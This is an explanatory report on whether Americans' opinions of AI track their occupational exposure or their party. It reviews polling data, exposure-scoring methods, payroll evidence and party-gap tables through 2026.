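# Is public opinion on AI shaped by occupation and economic exposure or by party?

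## What would it mean for opinion on AI to follow occupation rather than party?

Pollsters now regularly ask Americans about artificial intelligence (AI), and the prevailing mood is wary. About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026), published in August 2026 by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. Observers have two rival explanations for who is more concerned, one based on occupation and economic exposure and the other on party.

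One explanation is that people's views of AI depend on how much of their work it can do or greatly speed up. Researchers call this share of an occupation's tasks its occupational exposure, which is high for translators and programmers and low for roofers. The other explanation is that people's views depend on their party. Democrats and Republicans disagree on most American issues, and AI may be becoming another.

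If opinion on AI follows occupation, a Democrat and a Republican who both write software should hold similar views, as should a Democrat and a Republican who both repair roofs, and the programmers should differ from the roofers. If it follows party, the Democratic programmer should agree with the Democratic roofer. The programmers' shared view could be favorable, because an exposure score counts tasks without measuring whether the worker gains or loses. Workers' perceived exposure, meaning what they themselves expect, may also differ from the researchers' score. Occupation and party could both shape opinion, or age or something else could matter more than either.

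### Four outcomes that polls measure

People who argue about "opinion on AI" are often talking about different survey questions. Whether people use AI, whether they fear for their own jobs, how they think AI affects society and which laws they want are separate outcomes, and a person's occupation may predict one well and another not at all.

AI use, which is a behaviour rather than an opinion, depends heavily on the kind of work. In *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of American workers published in August by the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and conducted with the polling firm Ipsos, 54% of white-collar workers used AI at work at least monthly, against 21% of blue-collar workers. Only 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, according to a September Gallup report, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). That was up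 seven points from a year before, and the worry was about technology in general, not just AI.

Pew's measure of concern and excitement belongs to the third outcome, the judgement of AI as a whole. On the fourth, what government should do, Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten adults wanted Washington to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. The figure comes from a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago. A total that high is compatible with either claim. It could even include a large party gap, since two parties of equal size, one unanimous and the other at 60%, would produce it.

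The Groundwork survey asked the same workers about several of these outcomes. Among workers with a college degree, 46% expected AI to help them and improve their own jobs, against 19% of those with a high school education. But two-thirds of all workers expected AI to make work in general worse by eliminating jobs and adding pressure, and Groundwork found that answer consistent across race, gender, education and income. Workers' place in the labour market was a good guide to whether they used AI and what they expected for themselves, but a poor guide to what they expected for workers in general.

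### Self-interest, the national economy and party cues

Exposure to AI at work could shape the laws people want, most obviously through self-interest, with people backing whatever protects their own income. Political scientists have looked for this effect for decades and have mostly found less of it than they expected. Sears, Lau and colleagues (1980), in *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting*, examined American views on unemployment, national health insurance, busing and law and order. Their measures of self-interest had very little effect, while ideology, racial prejudice and party identification (the party a person says they belong to or lean towards) had major effects. Self-interest did not matter more among the politically sophisticated or among people who saw the issue as a major national problem.

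*Support for Free Trade* (Mansfield and Mutz 2009) argues that citizens have trouble linking their own finances to public policy. People who lose a job rarely blame the government for it, but people who learn that unemployment is rising across the country often do, whether or not they have work themselves. Political scientists call worry about the country or the economy as a whole sociotropic concern, after *Sociotropic Politics* (Kinder and Kiewiet 1981), which contrasted citizens' own economic predicament with their assessment of the nation's. *Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (Mutz and Kim 2017) points out that Kinder and Kiewiet rejected reading this as a contrast between selfish and altruistic people. A bookkeeper may worry about national job losses because she expects to lose her own job.

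The trade study is probably the closest model for a test on AI, since trade also helps some workers and hurts others. Mansfield and Mutz surveyed working and temporarily unemployed Americans by telephone in 2004 and online in 2007. They recorded each person's occupation, its average wage, and how far the person's industry relied on exports or competed with imports. They also asked how trade had affected the respondent's family and the country. Wages and industry predicted support for trade poorly, while beliefs about the effect on the country were among the strongest predictors. Graduates favoured trade, which Mansfield and Mutz attributed more to attitudes towards outsiders than to skill.

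The parallel with trade is imperfect because AI reaches more workplaces directly. Most Americans work in sectors that neither export nor face imports, and respondents most often said trade had no effect on their families. Three in ten workers in the Groundwork survey, however, used AI at work at least weekly. Personal experience could therefore shape opinion on AI more than it shaped opinion on trade.

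Self-interest predicts policy views mainly when the stakes are large, clear and certain. Mansfield and Mutz give the example of smoking rules, where people's views depend on whether they smoke. Chong, Citrin and Conley (2001), in *When Self-Interest Matters*, ran an experiment in a national survey that asked about Social Security reform, the tax deduction for mortgage interest and health benefits for domestic partners. People followed their own interest more when their stake was clear or when the researchers first prompted them to think about personal costs and benefits. Prompting them to think about the wider public weakened the effect but didn't remove it, and people with little at stake relied more on their values.

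By that standard AI is a mixed case. Voice actors would have a stake as clear as a smoker's in a law that barred studios from replacing them with synthetic voices, but hardly any occupation would have such a stake in a law that required developers to test their most advanced models for severe risks. The occupational claim is therefore more likely to hold for laws about jobs than for AI safety legislation, meaning laws on severe risks from advanced AI, such as those requiring testing, incident reporting and means of shutting systems down.

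Weeden and Kurzban (2017), in *Self-Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes*, dispute the view that self-interest usually has little influence on political attitudes. They argue that scholars missed its influence by defining it narrowly, declaring ordinary demographic differences uninterpretable and treating a group's interest as separate from its members'. This dispute affects how to read AI polls. If graduates like AI more than other workers do because it makes them more productive, Weeden and Kurzban would count the difference as self-interest. Sears and colleagues saw problems in reading demographic differences that way.

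The partisan claim relies on party cues, which are signals of where a party or its leaders stand that supporters may adopt as their own view. Donald Trump has taken both liberal and conservative positions at various times, so Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology*, could use real statements of both kinds to separate loyalty from ideology. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people with little political knowledge were the most likely to accept a position attributed to Trump, whether it was liberal or conservative.

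Party cues lose force when people know what a policy does. In an experiment that its researchers summarised on the London School of Economics' blog site (LSE, 2019), Democrats supported whichever of sales or income taxes their party backed, until they learned that sales taxes fall harder on the poor. In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and Mckay (2026) found in two large experiments that policy information weakened party cues, but effortful thinking alone did not. When researchers interviewed the same people twice for *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking*, they found that cues also moved people less on issues they already cared about.

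AI policy is new and technical, so party cues can influence opinion on it. Workers who use AI every day may be harder to sway, because they know more about it and have more reason to care. If so, Democrats and Republicans in jobs exposed to AI should differ less in their views on it than those in other jobs, a prediction that the simple version of the occupational claim leaves out.

The mix of jobs within a party shifts slowly, so occupation can hardly explain a rapid change in the gap between parties. In 2024 the reputation score of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By May 2026 the difference was 12 points, as Axios (2026) reported from its annual poll with Harris. The White House had changed hands in between, which is consistent with people taking cues from party leaders, though supporters of the two parties may also have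 reacted differently to the same news about the company.

Sociotropic concern and party are hard to separate too. Hansford and Gomez (2015), in *Reevaluating the Sociotropic Economic Voting Hypothesis*, warn that people's views of the national economy may result from their vote as well as cause it. Similarly, if a survey found that people who think AI harms the country want stricter rules, party could still be the source of both opinions.

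### How a difference in jobs can look like a difference in party

Democrats and Republicans do somewhat different kinds of work, so a poll that compares the parties partly compares occupations. A composition effect is a difference between two groups that arises because their members differ in something else, such as education or occupation. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of party A and 40% of party B do office work, and that 50% of office workers but 30% of other people worry about AI, whatever their party. Then 42% of party A and 38% of party B would worry about AI, and the gap would come entirely from occupation.

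| Invented figures, as a share of each party | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Do office work | 60% | 40% |
| Do office work and worry (half of the office workers) | 30% | 20% |
| Do other work and worry (30% of the rest) | 12% | 18% |
| Worry, all members | 42% | 38% |

A pollster who recorded only party would find worry about AI 4 points more common in party A than in party B, even though the parties do not differ among office workers or among everyone else. The gap arises because the parties differ by 20 points in the share of members who do office work, and office workers differ from other people by 20 points in the share who worry. Multiplying the two differences gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 points.

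Because the two differences multiply, a composition effect is usually much smaller than the occupational difference behind it. Even if every office worker worried and nobody else did, the gap between A and B would be only 20 points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll of September 18–21, 2026, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The party gap, the difference in percentage points between Democrats and Republicans giving the same answer, was 24 points. Parties that differed in their work only as much as A and B do could not produce a gap that large through office work alone.

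The same arithmetic can also produce a difference between occupations when only party matters. If the job mix stays the same, the parties are equal in size, and 50% of A and 30% of B worry whatever their job, then 42% of office workers worry, since 60% of them now belong to A, compared with 38% of everyone else. The raw numbers are the same as before, but this time the difference between occupations comes entirely from party.

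Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found a composition effect in the use of AI. In their Gallup panel of workers, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans reported frequent use in the first quarter of 2026. The difference lost statistical significance after they adjusted for education, and it reversed once they also accounted for occupation and industry. This finding concerns behaviour at work and does not show that partisan differences in opinion about AI would disappear in the same way. Brookings, a Washington think tank, made a related point when it mapped exposure to AI by county, noting that the political pattern reflects where people work and does not measure what they believe.

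### What would count as evidence

Raw gaps in opinion between groups are the weakest evidence about causes, though politicians have good reason to care about them, since they face voters as they are. Regression gives better evidence by comparing people who are alike in other measured respects. If the occupational claim is right, the party gap should shrink towards zero among people in the same job, while the differences between jobs should remain among people of the same party. If the partisan claim is right, the reverse should happen. Regression cannot adjust for traits that nobody measured, and controlling for party can remove part of occupation's effect. If a career in teaching helped make someone a Democrat, some of the apparent influence of party began with the job.

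Researchers also report the share of variation explained, meaning how much of the difference between individuals a predictor accounts for. This share looks tiny even when the effect is large. In the first invented example, with parties of equal size, office workers and others are 20 points apart in worry, but office work explains only about 4% of the variation (a variance between groups of 0.01 out of a total of 0.24). Party explains about 0.2%. A figure of 4% is therefore no reason to dismiss occupation, and the useful comparison is between predictors in the same survey.

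Survey experiments give the firmest evidence of cause, because researchers randomly vary the information respondents see and can attribute differences in their answers to it. Researchers can't randomly assign people a job or a party, so these experiments test how self-interest and party cues affect opinion, but don't measure the total influence of either a job or a party. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) gave people news about technology's effect on either routine or white-collar work. They expected support for regulation to rise most among people whose own kind of work was in the news. Respondents' views changed only modestly on average, but those who knew more about technology responded strongly and in the expected direction, which roughly fits the older research on clear stakes.

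## How is a worker's exposure to AI measured, and do exposed workers see it?

Testing whether opinion on AI follows occupation requires a measure of each job's exposure to AI. The most widely cited scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The scores are based on what AI could do with the tasks in a job, whether or not anyone in that job was using it.

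### Scoring a job task by task

Eloundou and colleagues started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. The version they used held 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. For example, one task of a computer systems engineer is to monitor a system's operation for potential problems. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, judged whether access to a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would at least halve the time a person needs for each task without lowering the quality.

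If it would not, the task is unexposed (E0). If the chatbot alone is enough, the task is directly exposed (E1). Some tasks pass only when someone builds further software around the model, such as a tool that searches a company's own files, and these are exposed with added software (E2). An occupation's score is the share of its tasks labelled E1 plus half the share labelled E2:

exposure = E1 + 0.5 × E2

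Tasks that need the AI to handle images have a separate label, E3, and also count half.

Consider two invented jobs. Job A has 20 tasks, of which 6 are E1 (a chatbot alone can speed them up) and 8 are E2 (they also need added software). The E1 share is 0.30 and the E2 share is 0.40, so the score is 0.30 + (0.5 × 0.40) = 0.50. Job B has 9 E1 tasks and 1 E2 task.

| Invented jobs with 20 tasks each | Job A | Job B |
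|---|---|---|
| Directly exposed tasks (E1) | 6 | 9 |
| Tasks exposed with added software (E2) | 8 | 1 |
| Unexposed tasks (E0) | 6 | 10 |
| Score if E2 tasks count for nothing | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Score if E2 tasks count half (the standard) | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| Score if E2 tasks count in full | 0.70 | 0.50 |

At the standard weight, job A is slightly more exposed than job B, but if only the unaided chatbot counts, job B is much more exposed. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed*, argue that no data can settle which weight is right, because the weight reflects how much to count a speed-up that depends on software beyond the chatbot. They had seven newer AI models rate the O\*NET tasks again and adjusted the results to match observed use of AI. The resulting index shows fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores at the standard weight, but more when only direct exposure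 counts.

The 2023 study was just as sensitive to this choice. According to the human raters, only 3% of American workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a language model alone. Up to 49% had half or more exposed once the researchers included added software and other kinds of generative AI. A headline figure for how many workers AI "affects" can therefore vary many times over because of a choice few readers will notice.

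The scores also depend on the rater. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which three newer models applied the 2023 instructions and assigned average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental with physical work. The paper also cites research that compared a decade of exposure measures and found that they correlate weakly, and sometimes negatively, with one another.

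Another weakness is that these measures treat a job as a list of tasks. Eloundou and colleagues warned that if such a list does not represent how people really work, most of their analysis would fail. Trust between a social worker and a family, for example, is hard to list as a task and harder to time. Even so, economists were still using the 2023 scores in 2026, partly because the scores were not designed to be updated regularly.

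### Counting what people ask a chatbot

Other researchers base their measures on how people already use AI. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes an index that matches anonymised conversations to O\*NET tasks. Two of its researchers, Massenkoff and McCrory, used these data to score each task. Mouchel and colleagues explain that a task scores above zero only if it has at least 100 observations in the sample and the 2023 study rated it 0.5 or higher. The score then rises with the share of users who hand the task over to Claude rather than work through it with Claude.

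The second condition makes the usage index depend on the older one, so it is not an independent check. A task that the 2023 raters judged unexposed scores zero however many people use Claude for it. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match scored above zero. Some tasks score zero because AI cannot help with them, and others because people use a different product for them, as many lawyers do.

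Chatbot users are also a poor sample of the workforce. *Who Uses AI* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) found that computing occupations produced 32% of consumer conversations in its Claude data but accounted for only 3.4% of American jobs. Food preparation workers accounted for 8.8% of jobs and 0.7% of conversations. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the scores to match the workforce, the estimated relationship between exposure and employment shrank by 42% for an index built on Microsoft's Copilot and by 93% for one built on Claude. They add that conversation logs are better at capturing where AI helps workers than where it replaces them. A translator who has lost her work to AI, for example, no longer appears in the logs as someone using it to translate.

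Errors in measuring exposure can make it look less important relative to party than it is. A pollster learns a person's party by asking, whereas a researcher usually has to infer exposure from a job title. As a hypothetical example, suppose that true exposure has a correlation of 0.30 with worry about AI, that a published score has a correlation of 0.50 with true exposure, and that the errors in the score are random. The score's correlation with worry will then be only 0.15, and it will seem to explain about 2% of the variation in worry when true exposure explains 9%. Party is measured much more accurately, so if a regression finds that exposure matters little beside party, some of the difference may come from the poor measurement of exposure.

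The errors in usage indices vary systematically with the kinds of people who sign up, so they could bias an estimate in either direction. Even a simple question, such as whether Democrats hold more exposed jobs than Republicans, could have different answers on different indices.

### Help, replacement and the payroll data

If AI lets a translator finish a contract in half the time, clients may order twice as many translations, or the agency may keep half as many translators. Her exposure score is the same either way. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025) found that the most exposed American jobs were concentrated in white-collar roles such as analyst and engineer, and projected growth in many of those roles.

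How people use AI seems to matter more for pay than how much they use it. Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers* linked Claude conversations to wages by occupation. Exposure to AI that does the task for the worker was associated with lower hourly pay, while exposure to AI that supports the worker was associated with higher pay. The two nearly cancelled out, so the overall association between exposure and pay was small and positive.

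The same researchers found that highly exposed workers tend to have more education and higher earnings. Such workers are often the best placed to adapt, since savings give them time to look for work and a degree can qualify them for more than one occupation. This is an inference from pay and schooling, and it does not hold for every exposed job. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) ranked British workers by exposure and put higher managers, professionals and technical workers at the 69th percentile on average, and the next group down, which includes clerical staff, at the 65th. Filing clerks may be almost as exposed as solicitors, but solicitors have far more savings and education to help them adapt.

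The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five equal groups using the 2023 exposure scores and measures changes in employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

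Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment across all ages rose even in the most exposed group, by about 4%, compared with 6% overall. Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present their figures as the effect of AI. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have a college degree also halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 points to 9. Something else could have been hurting young graduates, or the adjustment could be removing part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

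Most people now working in exposed occupations have not lost anything to AI, so their views probably rest more on expectation than on experience. The people with the clearest grievance may be young adults who were not hired into these occupations. A survey that assigns exposure by current occupation will record them as unemployed or as, say, café workers with low exposure.

### What workers expect for their own jobs

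The claim that occupation shapes opinion on AI is most plausible if exposed workers know they are exposed. Green, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, tested whether they do with a representative survey of Great Britain. They asked workers what risks and opportunities they expected from AI in their own occupation, and compared the answers with existing expert scores. About 10% expected to be winners, 24% expected to be losers, and roughly two-thirds expected neither.

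These expectations did correlate with the expert scores, so workers have some sense of which jobs are exposed to AI. The expectations also varied with education, gender, age and sector, and Green and colleagues conclude that occupational scores cannot account for who expects to gain or lose from AI. This is unsurprising, because a 23-year-old and a 50-year-old with the same job title have the same score, though the payroll data suggest they face quite different prospects.

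More recent surveys also find that white-collar workers and graduates are more worried than other workers. A King's College London survey, reported in Workplace Journal's *Majority of UK workers fear AI will cut jobs, KCL study finds* (2026), found that 45% of British graduate workers were worried about AI replacing their own job, compared with 34% of non-graduates. Most workers (55%) were not worried about their own job. Yet King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 56% of the British public agreed with a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. As in Groundwork's American survey, people expected worse for workers in general than for themselves.

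*What is Work For* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. The polling organisation More in Common ran the survey in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind, an AI developer where Jacobs also works. Among respondents with jobs, 40.4% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace them within ten years, compared with 28.8% of manual and service workers.

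Jacobs regards this as fully consistent with the evidence on which jobs are exposed to AI, which seems too strong. The comparison has only two tiers, and the upper, white-collar tier mixes managers and professionals with clerical and sales staff, so it does not test whether, say, a highly exposed analyst worries more than a less exposed manager. Also, 57% of the white-collar tier thought replacement unlikely.

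The percentages pool all four countries, and the Indian respondents, whom the pollster reached online, were 84% white-collar and unusually worried about automation. Some of the 12-point difference could therefore come from the mix of countries in the sample, although Jacobs reports that the study's main patterns hold in the three Western countries alone.

Workers aged 41 or under also saw a substantially higher risk of replacement than older workers. Jacobs cautions that they may simply have heard more about AI, but the difference would also fit with their having noticed that entry-level jobs were becoming scarcer.

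In Groundwork's survey, graduates were also more likely to expect AI to help them. Both results make sense if people with exposed jobs expect more change, good and bad. They will look like opponents of AI in a poll with questions only about threats, and like supporters in one with questions only about benefits.

Evidence is mixed on whether using AI makes people more or less fearful. Based on their surveys, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues suggest that workers learn from using AI what it can replace, and form beliefs about displacement long before anyone loses a job. In a European survey YouGov ran in spring 2025, users were much less fearful than non-users. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* reports that 48% of British non-users saw generative AI as a threat to their job security, compared with 21% of users.

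The two findings can both be true. People whose jobs AI helps are more likely to start using it, so users may be less worried on average even if using AI alarms some of them. The European question was also about job security in general, and a worker can believe that AI will take over much of her current work without feeling insecure in her job.

### Perceived threat and political views

In Britain, Green and colleagues found that expected winners and losers from AI supported redistribution to a similar degree but differed over immigration and over investment in education and training. A politician who proposed redistribution to appeal to the expected losers would therefore find the expected winners about as receptive.

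Jacobs studied perceived threat, comparing the politics of white-collar workers who think AI will replace them with those of manual and service workers who think the same. Respondents in all four countries rated AI's likely effect on their national political system over the next ten years. Workers who thought their own job more at risk gave less negative ratings, by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) for each standard deviation of perceived threat. The two groups did not differ significantly.

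These workers' other expectations help explain this. Jacobs sorted people by what they valued most in their work. Among those who expected AI to replace their job, about half of the people who valued purpose, community or status thought AI would increase the availability of work in their industry, compared with only 23% of those who worked mainly for pay. Many people seem to have understood replacement as a change of job within a growing field.

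When Jacobs measured the harm respondents expected to jobs across their industry, the relationship reversed. Each additional standard deviation of expected harm was associated with views of AI's political effects that were 0.41 to 0.54 standard deviations more negative. Similar wording in the two sets of questions may explain part of this association. Still, the result resembles the older finding on trade, where beliefs about the country predicted opinion better than a person's own position did. An industry lies somewhere between the person and the country, so concern about it could be self-interested, sociotropic or both.

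The tiers did diverge on economic policy, which Jacobs examined only among 1,667 British workers. White-collar workers who felt more threatened supported redistribution and corporate regulation more strongly, by about 0.14 standard deviations for each standard deviation of threat. Manual and service workers showed no such pattern, and the difference between the tiers, 0.20, was statistically significant.

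Manual and service workers who felt more threatened agreed slightly less with the claim that the political and economic system is rigged for the rich and powerful, while threat made almost no difference among white-collar workers. The relationship between perceived threat and voting for right-wing or populist parties did not differ between the tiers. The voting question covered all four countries.

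This mildly supports the occupational claim. Workers in the tier that researchers score as more exposed feel more threatened, and their sense of threat is associated with their views on economic policy. But the association is small, comes from one country, and concerns redistribution and corporate regulation in general. Respondents were not asked about AI laws.

White-collar workers also differ among themselves in ways that an occupational theory should explain. When Jacobs divided workers into nine occupational groups, managers who felt more threatened were clearly less pessimistic about AI's political effects (a coefficient of −0.28). Among clerical support staff, the relationship was close to zero and not statistically significant (−0.06). Exposure may mean opportunity less often for clerical workers than for any other group, though craft and trade workers resembled the managers (−0.26).

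Jacobs cautions that the data cannot establish the direction of any of these relationships. People who already distrust the economic system may be quicker to see AI as a threat to their job, and general pessimism could lead people to report both. A survey experiment would come closer to separating cause from effect.

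## How far apart are Democrats and Republicans on AI?

In Jacobs's survey, white-collar workers were 12 points more likely than manual and service workers to expect AI to replace them. The gap between Democrats and Republicans is twice that size on some questions about AI and almost zero on others. On several questions, Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2023 or 2024, but Democrats are now more worried.

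### Pew's measure of concern, 2021 to 2026

Every year since 2021, Pew has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The 2021 question also described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks such as recognising speech (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the 2021 figures are not strictly comparable with later ones.

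Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but by 2025 the two parties were about equally worried. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, and Tech Brew (2025) put the Republican figure about 15 points higher. In 2023, the figures were 46% for Democrats and 59% for Republicans. By June 2025, they were 51% for Democrats and 50% for Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), based on a survey of 5,023 adults. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

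The total for all adults obscures most of this movement. It rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, as concern grew by similar amounts in both parties. Over the next two years it fell only to 50%, because Republicans became less worried while Democrats became more worried.

In June 2026 the total was back at 52%, but Park breaks that result down by age, not by party. If the parties had kept moving as they did from 2023 to 2025, Democrats would by then have been about 8 points more concerned than Republicans, though that projection rests on only two surveys. Democrats were, however, more pessimistic on another question in the June 2026 survey, with 60% of them and 45% of Republicans expecting AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries (Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026).

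### Party gaps in 2026

Several other polls from 2026 do report results by party. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes a February and March survey of 1,330 adult citizens by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults. YouGov (2026) polled for the *Economist* from May 29 to June 1, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked about AI's risks in a July survey. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a September online poll of 1,007 likely voters.

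The table orders the results by the size of the party gap. "D" means the figure is higher among Democrats, and "R" means it is higher among Republicans.

| Answer | Date in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | September 15–16 | 4% | 40% | R +36 | *Trump and AI* |
| The risks of AI are very serious | September 18–21 | 53% | 29% | D +24 | YouGov |
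| Government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March | 77% | 53% | D +24 | ScienceBlog |
| AI in the US is developing too quickly | September 24–28 | 76% | 54% | D +22 | Labow |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | June 22–28 | 34% | 54% | R +20 | Pew Research Center |
| Worried about losing job or hours to AI (workers only) | February–March | 50% | 32% | D +18 | ScienceBlog |
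| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries | June 22–28 | 60% | 45% | D +15 | Pew Research Center |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI effectively | February 17–23 | 74% | 61% | D +13 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | February 17–23 | 65% | 53% | D +12 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Opinion of AI has become more positive in the past year | By May | 35% | 44% | R +9 | Axios |
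| AI will harm own career opportunities and wages | By May | 40% | 32% | D +8 | Axios |
| Prioritise safety over innovation in AI | September 15–16 | 80% | 73% | D +7 | *Trump and AI* |
| AI is advancing too quickly | May 29–June 1 | 71% | 66% | D +5 | YouGov |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | July | 85% | 84% | D +1 | University of Wisconsin–Madison |

Democrats and Republicans can differ widely on AI and still have majorities on the same side. Most Democrats and most Republicans said that government had done too little and that AI was developing too quickly, although the Republican majorities were slim. But a majority of Democrats said the risks are very serious, compared with fewer than a third of Republicans.

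The party gap on AI risk depends heavily on which answers a poll counts. Wisconsin's figure combines everyone who called AI somewhat, mostly or very risky for society, and by that measure the parties are indistinguishable. YouGov's figure counts only people who chose "very serious", and the gap is 24 points. The parties may agree that AI is risky while disagreeing about how much that matters. The polls were also about two months apart, so some of the difference between them could reflect a real change in opinion.

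### Did the gap on pace really widen?

In a poll at the start of June, Democrats were 5 points more likely than Republicans to say AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll in late September, the gap was 22 points, with the Democratic figure 5 points higher than in June and the Republican figure 12 points lower. The overall share who said this was almost the same in the two polls, at 65% and 64%, and Pew's figure in February was 63%.

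Chance could explain part of this. A gap between two groups is less certain than either group's own figure, because both figures can be off. AP-NORC's July poll of 1,165 adults had margins of error of 5.4 points for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans (AP-NORC 2026). The margin on the gap is the square root of 5.4² + 6.0², or about 8 points, so a party gap of 5 points in a poll of that size could easily be noise.

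Economist/YouGov (2026) gives an overall margin of error of 3.5 points for the earlier poll of 1,604 citizens. If each party made up about a third of them, the margin on the gap between the parties was 8 to 9 points. For AP-NORC's September poll of 2,140 adults, the margin on the gap was roughly 6 points. Combined, these give a margin of about 11 points on the change in the gap. The observed change was 17 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it.

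The polls also recruited people differently, since AP-NORC selects its panel at random and YouGov lets people sign up. AP-NORC asked about AI technology in the United States, and YouGov asked about AI in general. Neither difference seems likely to shift Republicans by 12 points and Democrats in the opposite direction, so a good part of the widening was probably real. It came after President Trump attacked people who warn of AI's dangers, as Rothschild (2026) reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*.

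Republican opinion can also change quickly in the other direction. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, tracks AI's net rating, which is the share of people who view it favourably minus the share who view it unfavourably. Among Republicans it was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 and +15 in early October, according to its *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). Some of that swing is probably sampling error, since Republicans are only part of the sample, but it is still a reason not to read too much into a single month's party gap.

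### Regulation and jobs

In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said government had done too little to regulate AI, a majority in both parties. ScienceBlog's article on the survey opens with the claim that the party gap on regulating AI "shrinks to almost nothing", but the figures it reports show a gap of 24 points.

The article compares AI with other issues using a different question, whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump. The partisan gap on AI was 65 points, still large but the smallest of any issue tested. The gap was 75 points on immigration and 76 on inflation. AI was also unusual in that 24% of people thought Harris and Trump would have done roughly the same job, compared with 7% on immigration.

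Democrats worry more than Republicans about AI's effect on their work, but the size of the gap depends on the question. When Annenberg asked employed people whether they worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI, the gap was 18 points. When the Axios Harris poll asked people whether they expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages, the gap was 8 points. The Republican figure was 32% in both polls, so the gaps differ because more Democrats reported worry in the first poll than expected harm in the second.

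Some of the gap on jobs probably has little to do with AI. With a Republican in the White House, Democrats are more pessimistic about their finances and the economy in general. The Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2026) surveyed 2,150 registered voters on November 20–23, and 55% of Democrats said their personal finances were getting worse, compared with 31% of Republicans. Just 18% of Democrats thought the economy was on the right track, compared with 57% of Republicans. The 24-point gap on personal finances is wider than either gap on AI and work.

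Pew's July survey of 3,554 adults supports this reading. It found that 49% were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. In *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) report that Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about most of the economic issues in the survey. The gaps were widest on unemployment and the costs of healthcare, housing and food. The gap on AI was smaller, so AI was one of the less partisan economic worries that summer.

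Republicans and Democrats also differ more over how AI will affect their own lives than over how it will affect the economy. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, 46% of Republicans expected AI to affect their own lives positively and 28% negatively, while Democrats more often expected a negative effect. Republicans, Democrats and independents were all more likely to expect AI to harm the economy than help it, although Republicans were more evenly split.

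### Trust in government and companies

Democrats are now less confident than Republicans in the US government to regulate AI effectively, a reversal since 2024. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in February 2026, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The overall share rose only from 62% to 67%.

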